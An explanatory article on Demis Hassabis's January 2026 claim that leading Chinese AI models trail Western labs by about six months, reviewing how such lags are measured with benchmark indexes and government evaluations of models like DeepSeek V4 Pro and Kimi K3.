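# Demis Hassabis's January 2026 claim that Chinese AI models trail Western labs by months

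## What did Hassabis say, and in what setting?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told several interviewers that Chinese AI models were only months behind the best Western ones. Within days he estimated the gap at about six months. He added that Chinese companies had become good at catching up but had not yet moved ahead of the leaders with innovations of their own. He also thought the West had overreacted a year earlier, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American products at what looked like a fraction of their cost.

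The models in question are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves. In the industry, the *frontier* means the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. Companies often keep stronger models in-house for a while, so outsiders usually judge the frontier by what the public can use. A six-month lag would mean that the best Chinese models of January 2026 were about level with the best Western models of July 2025.

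### The speaker and his company

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The short biography printed with Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) highlights AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting a protein's shape. The protein work led to his 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as Fortune (2026) noted in a February profile. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. The merged laboratory builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features in its search engine.

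Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 Google published two staff messages, by Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, under the title *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In the first, Pichai announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would go on leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, wrote that the change formalised Hassabis's earlier shift from daily management toward strategy and science. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) gave a less favourable account, reporting that Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI start-ups, and had still not released a new flagship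 Gemini planned for June.

When Hassabis compared Chinese and Western models in January, he was a sitting chief executive with a Western model to sell. Pichai and Hassabis say the Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users and describe strong demand from developers and businesses. Chinese companies court many of the same developers, often at much lower prices. Customers who believe that Chinese laboratories only follow have one more reason to stay with a company that leads. Hassabis judged those laboratories by whether they can invent, which is also the measure on which Google looks best. In the Bloomberg interview where he gave the six-month figure, he said that Google and DeepMind had together invented about 90 per cent of the breakthroughs on which the modern industry relies. Alphabet was also spending heavily on data centres, which made a story about a cheap Chinese rival awkward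 for it.

Hassabis offered no data for his six-month estimate, and his own company competes with the Chinese labs. Those are reasons to treat the estimate with care, but hardly to dismiss it. Conceding that a rival is six months behind isn't flattering, and the head of a frontier lab sees more of the evidence than most outsiders do. The common suspicion that executives talk up a close race to ward off regulation fits Hassabis poorly, because he told Bloomberg that he would probably support a pause in AI development if every company and every country joined in, and that a pause by the West alone would be useless.

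Google's position also slipped. In January Hassabis said that Gemini 3, released two months earlier, had brought Google back to the state of the art. By June, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Google's top models often ranked outside the first five on leaderboards for benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Those ahead of Google included Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Zhipu and MiniMax.

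### Three interviews in a week

The first interview was with the business broadcaster CNBC, which released it on 16 January 2026 as the opening episode of a podcast, The Tech Download. Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach interviewed Hassabis for most of an hour, mainly about Google's research and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. He said of the Chinese models, "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point," but did not say how many months. *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* (Neowin) and *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (Gülen, 2026) quote the same words. According to Gülen, he also said that the Chinese were closer than people had expected one or two years before.

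Its timing helped the remark spread. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but the White House had recently indicated that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 there, a better chip than Chinese buyers had been allowed before. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported the remark alongside this news, and added that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in selling chips, had also called the American lead small.

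About four days later, Emily Chang interviewed Hassabis for Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, where he gave a figure for the gap almost in passing. Chang recalled that DeepSeek had seemed "cataclysmic" for the West a year earlier, remarked that China had been quieter since, and asked whether his opinion of the competition had changed. Hassabis said that it hadn't really, and that he had never thought DeepSeek cataclysmic. He called the leading Chinese companies very capable and said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was probably the most capable of them. He then said "they're maybe only six months behind, not one or two years behind the frontier."

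In Hassabis's answer, "they" directly follows "companies like ByteDance", so the most natural reading is that the six months refer to the strongest Chinese developers. But he then said that DeepSeek had shown this, which widens the reference again to the leading Chinese companies as a group. He was not describing the average Chinese model on either reading, and he did not name any specific Chinese or Western model.

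The third interview, with the Financial Times, belongs to the same week. There he put the gap at "six months or so".

Hassabis also made the claim in a conversation recorded at Davos by The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper. According to the published description of the recording, *Demis Hassabis on China, Apple and AGI*, he said China is only months behind the West but lacks frontier breakthroughs. He had already expressed this view in late 2025, in a conversation with Mike Allen of the American news site Axios. TeamDay's summary of that conversation, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, gives the Western lead as "months, not years" and includes the same caveat about innovation.

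In all of these conversations, Hassabis said the gap was months, rejected the older idea that it was years, and doubted whether China could take the lead. His later figure of six months is more precise than "a matter of months", which could mean anything from two to eleven, but consistent with it. To CNBC he spoke of Chinese models in general against Western ones, while his Bloomberg answer made a narrower comparison between the best Chinese companies and the frontier. He hedged every time, with a "maybe" or an "or so", and was giving an informed impression in round numbers, in conversation, rather than reporting a measurement.

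Other outlets changed the statement when they repeated it. TechCentral.ie reported him as suggesting that the gap would close in a matter of months, and Neowin opened its story by saying China might reach the frontier within a few months. Hassabis told CNBC and Bloomberg how far behind China was, but did not forecast when it would catch up. TelecomLive's *‘China is moving incredibly fast,’ Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis warns* moved the CNBC remark to Davos and dated it 15 January, four days before the meeting there opened. PickAI's *DeepMind CEO on the AI Race* has him estimating "6 to 12 months" at Davos. The upper end of that range is double what he told either Bloomberg or the Financial Times.

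### What he said in support

Hassabis also made several other claims, which could hold even if his estimate is wrong, or fail even if it is right. The most important is that Chinese companies have "yet to show they can innovate beyond the frontier". According to TechCentral.ie, the example of such innovation he gave CNBC was the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models are built on. He attributed the lack of comparable Chinese innovation more to mindset than to a shortage of chips. He called the Western response to DeepSeek "a massive overreaction", though he granted that the model was impressive.

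He also said that DeepSeek had trained partly on the outputs of Western models, a practice known as distillation. For that reason, he thought the company had exaggerated how little *compute* it needed. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. He had made a similar complaint in February 2025, a few weeks after R1 came out, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that DeepSeek seemed "to have relied on some Western models to distill from", and noted that he offered no specifics. Finally, he saw Chinese firms as concentrating on near-term applications at the expense of longer-range research.

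Someone could accept the six-month estimate and reject the other claims on this list, or the reverse. But the claims are related in one way, because how Chinese developers catch up affects whether they can close the gap. If they learn largely from what Western companies release, they have to wait for those releases, so some lag would persist however skilled they became. If they rely mainly on their own research, they could in principle overtake Western companies.

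### The Chinese developers

Hassabis named only two Chinese companies in his answer to Chang, DeepSeek and ByteDance. Accounts of the CNBC interview mention others. TechCentral.ie says he pointed to Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, though that list may have been background added by CNBC.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. It was little known abroad until January 2025, when it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. R1 is an *open-weight* model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt an open-weight model without paying the developer or asking permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet.

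Alibaba, also based in Hangzhou, is one of China's largest e-commerce and cloud-computing companies. Its Qwen models range from ones small enough for a phone to very large ones. Developers around the world have built on the open-weight versions, but Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed. It is more like Google than like DeepSeek because it has a big existing business to pay for the research and a cloud service to sell the results through.

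Moonshot AI and Zhipu are Beijing start-ups. Moonshot, founded in 2023, calls both its chatbot and the underlying models Kimi. In July 2025 it released the weights, or parameters, of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion of them. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019. It operates abroad as Z.ai, and its models are called GLM. MiniMax, the other company in Fortune's June report, is a Shanghai start-up.

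Hassabis's claim is harder to check for ByteDance, which he thought was closest to the frontier, than for other Chinese companies. ByteDance has an enormous audience in China through Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and its chatbot Doubao. It has published some open-weight models, but it keeps its most capable ones closed and sells them mostly inside China. Western researchers who compare the two countries' models often use open-weight ones because they can run them themselves, so their comparisons can leave ByteDance out.

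## What does "six months behind" mean, and how is it measured?

Hassabis's six-month figure describes how long ago the leaders were at the followers' present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous independent analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this the *backward-looking gap* and separates it from the *forward-looking gap*, which is how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' present level. The backward-looking gap can be calculated from existing test results, while the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, staff and the pace of improvement on each side.

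The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps have the same length only if both sides improve at the same pace. Suppose the leaders are 7 points ahead on some scale of ability and gain 14 points a year. The backward-looking gap is their lead divided by their speed, so they passed the followers' present level six months ago. The forward-looking gap is the same lead divided by the followers' speed. Followers who also gain 14 points a year will need six months to reach the leaders' present level, but followers who gain 10.5 points a year will need eight.

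A lag in months therefore only partly describes a lead. If the leaders begin to improve twice as fast, a six-month lag represents twice as large a difference in ability.

### Models arrive in jumps

Progress is hard to date because companies release models a few weeks or months apart, and a new Chinese model seldom scores exactly the same as an earlier American one.

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the Western model that performs most like the Chinese one and count the months between their release dates. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this for hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, performs about as well on short, narrow tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In long simulated attacks on a company network, it gets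 about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The lag therefore differs by task even within hacking, and UK AISI reports it as a range.

An analyst can also compare the follower's model with two leading models, one slightly weaker and one slightly stronger. The leaders must have passed the follower's level at some point between those two releases. Counting from the release of the weaker model, which came out first, gives the longest possible lag, and counting from the release of the stronger one gives the shortest.

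The other option is to draw a smooth trend line through each side's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But the answer depends on the type of curve, and if a Chinese company has suddenly leapt forward, a trend line fitted mostly to its older models will understate the leap.

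The lag also depends on when it is measured. While the best Chinese model stays the same, its backward-looking gap grows by a month every month, and it drops abruptly when a better one comes out. A lag measured on the day of a strong Chinese release is therefore close to the smallest the method can give. This is one reason why lags vary so much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14.

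### Item response theory

All of these methods need a single score for each model. One benchmark rarely provides a good one, because strong models all get nearly full marks if the test is too easy and close to zero if it is too hard. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks, often with *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

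The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simple version. CAISI (2026) gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the difference is 0 and the model succeeds half the time. The probability rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 per cent at two units and 95 per cent at three. It falls to 27 per cent when ability is one unit below difficulty.

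At the start, the only known data are which models solved which tasks. A computer program tries out values for the abilities and difficulties, compares the predicted probabilities with the actual results, and adjusts the values until the predictions fit as well as possible. A task that only the strongest models solve ends up with a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks ends up with a high ability. The formula uses only the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the zero point is arbitrary.

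The formula is easier to interpret in terms of *odds*, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model that succeeds three times in four has odds of 3. Under CAISI's formula, the odds equal e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities and is the same for every task.

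Real models are less regular, since one may be better at mathematics and another at programming, and a single ability score averages over such differences. The statistical methods also have limits. Schools may test thousands of pupils on a few dozen questions, whereas AI researchers usually have few models and many questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 conditions, using data from six widely used benchmarks. They found that the estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when the set of models was small or its abilities were unusually distributed. CAISI's comparison covered 35 models, so close rankings on its scale are somewhat uncertain, though a very wide gap is less likely to be an artifact of the estimation method.

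### Two indexes with different recipes

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

performance = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope, which CAISI's version lacks. The slope measures how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML goes from 39 to 59 per cent, and on ARC-AGI from 25 to 72 per cent. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its own level, and WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

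Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It excludes models with fewer than four scores in the informative middle range and publishes an uncertainty interval for each estimate.

The index can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Suppose one model scored 90 per cent on an easy benchmark, another scored 50 per cent on a hard one, and a third took both and matched those scores. The third model links the two benchmarks, so all three models are probably about equally capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, connected 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way with only 1,324 scores, out of nearly 7,000 possible combinations.

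Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on a programming benchmark and worse on one about recognising places in images, where Google's Gemini models did better than expected. Google DeepMind, Hassabis's laboratory, funded the research and employed two of the five authors. Epoch AI publishes the code, though, and the formula doesn't use a model's country or company.

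Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, compares models more directly. It chooses a set of tests, sets their weights, runs every model under the same conditions, and averages the scores into its Intelligence Index. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, a test of office work counted for 20 per cent, tasks at a computer's command line for 16, banking customer service for 14 and scientific programming for 8. Together, these tests of programming and of *agents* (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) made up 58 per cent of the index. A gain of 10 points on the office test raised a model's index by 2 points, while the same gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raised it by 0.6.

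scaling01 objects that hand-picked weights ignore how hard each test is and how much it tells one about a model, and regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That's a reasonable description, but it doesn't make the index inferior for every purpose. A company choosing a model for office work may care more about usefulness than about some underlying general ability. The firm also gives every model the same tests, whereas the ECI relies partly on scores that developers report about themselves.

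A weighted average is awkward for measuring a lag over time because Artificial Analysis keeps changing how it calculates it. By the autumn, according to its methodology page, the firm had moved to a version with nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who keeps a public gallery of model designs, warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. To compare a new model with a year-old one, an analyst needs both scores from the same version.

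### The case of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, shows most clearly how much difference the choice of tests can make. The results, published on 1 May, cover nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Domain and benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
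| Software: PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

The overall scores are fitted abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. According to CAISI, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which would make the factor about 14. The two rules are almost the same,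 because tripling the odds every 200 points multiplies them by nine over 400 points.

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 and GPT-5.5's are between 12.5 and 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 60 per cent of the time. On one that V4 Pro solves 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can only do slightly better, at about 99 per cent, which is why the two models look so similar on the mathematics tests.

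The factor applies to individual tasks, not to a benchmark's total score. On the cyber test, with scores of 71 and 32 per cent, the odds of success differ by a factor of only about five. A benchmark mixes tasks of medium difficulty with tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, and these very easy and very hard tasks reduce the overall difference.

CAISI converted the scores into months by fitting a trend line to each country's best models across 16 benchmarks. The American line ran about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. That gap fits the closest match between individual models, since V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

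DeepSeek's published test results suggested a smaller gap. CAISI calculated that they put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek-AI's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is more modest, estimating from the model's reasoning results that V4 Pro trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". Chris McGuire, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), noted that the models DeepSeek used for comparison on reasoning and agent skills were roughly half a year old. The estimates range from two to eight months, even though they all concern the same model and were made within about a week of its release.

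In CAISI's table, V4 Pro is roughly level with Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks, and slightly ahead on four of those. Judged on those six alone, it would be about two months behind. It is far behind on the other three, which test hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond), translating code between programming languages (PortBench) and solving abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2). Whether the lag is two months or eight depends largely on how much those three tests should count.

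CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Among the nine listed tests, the three on which V4 Pro did badly therefore carry half the weight, while each mathematics test carries a fifteenth. Equal weighting is a natural default, but hacking isn't necessarily as important as mathematics or all of software engineering. The hacking domain also has only one listed benchmark, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

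Another objection is that CAISI built PortBench itself and had not published it, so outsiders could not check whether the tasks were fair or whether V4 Pro had suffered from a technical problem. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competing countries, so it is reasonable to ask for independent checks. But if the tasks were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would lose much of its value. V4 Pro also did badly on ARC-AGI-2's private questions, which partly answers the objection because those questions come from an independent non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation.

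CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which the Chinese model did well. To reduce the risk of a faulty set-up, it ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. It also gave the models the same software tools and the same limits on how much text they could process. The benchmarks could still have favored American models from the start.

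The cost comparison is the weakest part of the evaluation. CAISI excluded American models that were much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. This helps someone choosing between those two models, but it leaves out the choice many customers face, between a very cheap Chinese model and a much better, much more expensive American one. In June, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $0.04 for V4 Pro, $0.99 for GPT-5.5 and $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8.

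On the whole, CAISI's eight-month estimate is better evidence about broad capability than the two-month lag implied by DeepSeek's choice of tests, because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results and included some that no developer could have trained a model on. For mathematics and science questions alone, the two-month estimate is more accurate.

### One model, three different gaps

The measured gap depends heavily on the index used, even when one person does all the calculations. For example, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days scaling01 had calculated the following gaps for it.

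| | From nearby models or one company's trend | From national trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Lag on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Forward-looking gap to Claude Mythos Preview, on the ECI | 8.6 months | 11 months |

The best single estimate within the first range is about 1.5 months. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scores between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro but much closer to the older model, so its lag is near the upper end, at a little over five months. On both indexes, the trend lines give a longer lag than comparisons with nearby models do, as expected just after a strong Chinese release.

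The difference between the indexes comes largely from what they test. Kimi K3 did best on programming and agent tasks, which then made up most of the Artificial Analysis index. In a public contest for designing web pages, users ranked it above every other model. But on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's announcement listed 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agent skills and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, which is much better evidence of its programming and agent skills than of its general ability.

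The ECI figures are provisional. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 from the few results available, with a 90 per cent interval from about 154 to 158. The analyst also estimated a score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had published only a figure on its own version of the scale.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 without opening it to the general public, was so far ahead of Kimi K3 that it didn't affect the backward-looking gap, but it does affect the forward-looking one. On Moonshot's own trend, a Chinese model would reach 161 in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch. On the trend for China as a whole, one would reach it in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The uncertainty is large, with a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months for the national trend.

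scaling01 counts these months from April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July, the remaining wait would be only about five to eight months. Both numbers are legitimate. The longer one describes how long Anthropic would have kept such a capability out of Chinese competitors' reach, and the shorter one how long those competitors still had to work from the day of the announcement. Headlines rarely specify which they mean.

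### Gaps that the indexes miss

All of these comparisons depend on what companies choose to release, so the measured lag partly reflects differences in release habits. Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the launch, and American companies may hold back strong models for longer when they worry about misuse. scaling01 suspects that public comparisons understate the American lead for this reason, and thinks that more thorough safety testing might add another month. But Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders don't know how far ahead of the public ones they are.

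The indexes also don't adjust for a model's size or price. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 estimates that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. If that is right, Kimi K3's wins over Opus 4.8 partly reflect its larger size. Chinese models are often cheaper, however. In UK AISI's simulated network attacks, one long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. A buyer with a fixed budget can run a cheaper, weaker model many more times, which for some tasks makes up for part of the difference in ability.

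Finally, developers can tune a model to well-known tests without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than developers of closed ones, so the ECI may understate the gap between the two kinds of model. Since most of the Chinese models in these comparisons are open-weight, this would make China look closer than it is. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private test material to its index and gave that material more weight, expressly to prevent this.

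V4 Pro's poor results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 fit this suspicion but don't prove it. CAISI chose both tests partly because developers could not have trained on them, but they also require different skills from the public science and mathematics questions on which V4 Pro did well. V4 Pro did just as badly on CAISI's hacking test, even though that test's challenges come from a public training platform. To separate overfitting from real weakness, researchers would have to compare a model's scores on old, public questions with its scores on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.

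## Was six months a fair estimate in January 2026?

Six months was a fair estimate when Hassabis gave it, though probably a little low for general ability. The lag ranged from about three months to about nine in the measurements available at the time. It tended to be longest in hacking and software engineering, and shortest in mathematics and science questions.

### The gap on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI published the closest thing to a direct check the same month. It used its ECI to compare the best American and Chinese models on every day since 2023. American companies had developed every model at the frontier in that period, and Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

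Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score when Hassabis spoke, about two points above OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Four models from three Chinese companies had nearly equal scores, well below both.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI score | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 159.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 152.0 | 148.8 to 157.2 |
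| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5 to 148.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8 to 153.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 145.3 | 141.9 to 148.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 145.1 | 142.8 to 147.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0 to 147.2 |

None of the four comes from ByteDance, so if Hassabis was right to rank it first in China, the index missed some Chinese progress.

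Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day by taking the best Chinese score and counting back to the last time the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. When CNBC released its interview on 16 January 2026, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released on 16 April 2025, so the lag by this rule was nine months.

That is 50% longer than Hassabis's estimate, but a slightly higher score for one model would have removed most of the difference. Qwen3-Max scored 1.5 points below o3. If it had scored half a point higher, Epoch AI's rule would have treated the two as equal, and the count would have started on 9 July, when Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, raised the American record. The lag would then have been just over six months. The uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max is more than 13 points wide, so the index isn't really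 precise enough to distinguish a six-month lag from a nine-month one.

Epoch AI's estimates also changed as more test results came in. In its October 2025 data, o3 was almost six points below GPT-5. By January the gap between them was about three points.

### The US government's tests

CAISI published two evaluations of Chinese models in late 2025. The first, on 30 September, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other government agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also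 disputed DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness, since one of the American models performed about as well as V3.1 at a 35 per cent lower average cost.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." His statement suggests a lag of much more than six months, which the comparison doesn't establish. OpenAI released GPT-5 only two weeks before DeepSeek released V3.1, and comparing two models of the same age gives a difference in scores, not a lag in months. Lutnick also credited the evaluation to President Trump's AI policy, so he had a political reason to make the American lead sound large.

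The second evaluation is more useful for estimating the gap in months. In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on November 6, and compared its results with those of older models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the share of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (Aug 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
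|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CVE-Bench | 50.5% | 36.7% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Hacking: Cybench | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Knowledge: MMMLU | 83.2% | 82.2% | 87.7% | 83.8% |
| Science: GPQA | 83.8% | 79.3% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 93.1% | 86.2% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
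| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 66.7% |

Claude Opus 4 was five and a half months old when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, and it still did better on both hacking tests and on SWE-Bench Verified, so Kimi's lag in those areas was at least five and a half months and could have been considerably longer. In science and mathematics, Kimi beat Opus 4 comfortably, and on SMT 2025 it also slightly beat GPT-5, which was three months old. MMLU-Pro doesn't help much in estimating the lag, because all four models scored within about a point of one another. Six months is a reasonable compromise, but it is too short for hacking and too long for some of the mathematics.

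CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The scores suggest a somewhat larger improvement. Kimi scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and about seven points higher on each mathematics test, although it did no better on Cybench.

Other testers ranked the same model much closer to the top. Artificial Analysis (2025) placed it second, behind GPT-5, on its index of agent skills, mostly because it scored 93 per cent in a simulation of telephone-company customer service. But it won none of the firm's coding tests and came sixth on one that required working at a command line. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K2 Thinking as the strongest model from any company except OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while Epoch AI's index placed it 14th overall. Both rankings can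 be right because each of the three American companies had several models on the market.

### Did familiar tests flatter the Chinese models?

If Chinese companies tuned their models to well-known tests more than American ones did, the true gap in January was longer than public scores suggested.

Some of the evidence came from the AIME, a yearly mathematics contest for American school pupils. A model that had learned from old contest papers should do worse on a newer one of similar difficulty. When Artificial Analysis ran models on the 2024 and 2025 papers, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 fell from 89 to 76 per cent and Kimi K2 from 69 to 57. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 lost only one or two points. But Alibaba's Qwen3-235B also lost only two, while Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nine. Results from two other groups, GAIR and Vals, showed a smaller difference between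 the countries or almost none. At best, this suggests that some Chinese models had learned from old papers.

CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking also fit the suspicion. But, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the tests it did badly on required different skills from the tests it did well on. It did badly on hacking and software tasks, which take many steps, and best on questions with a single short answer.

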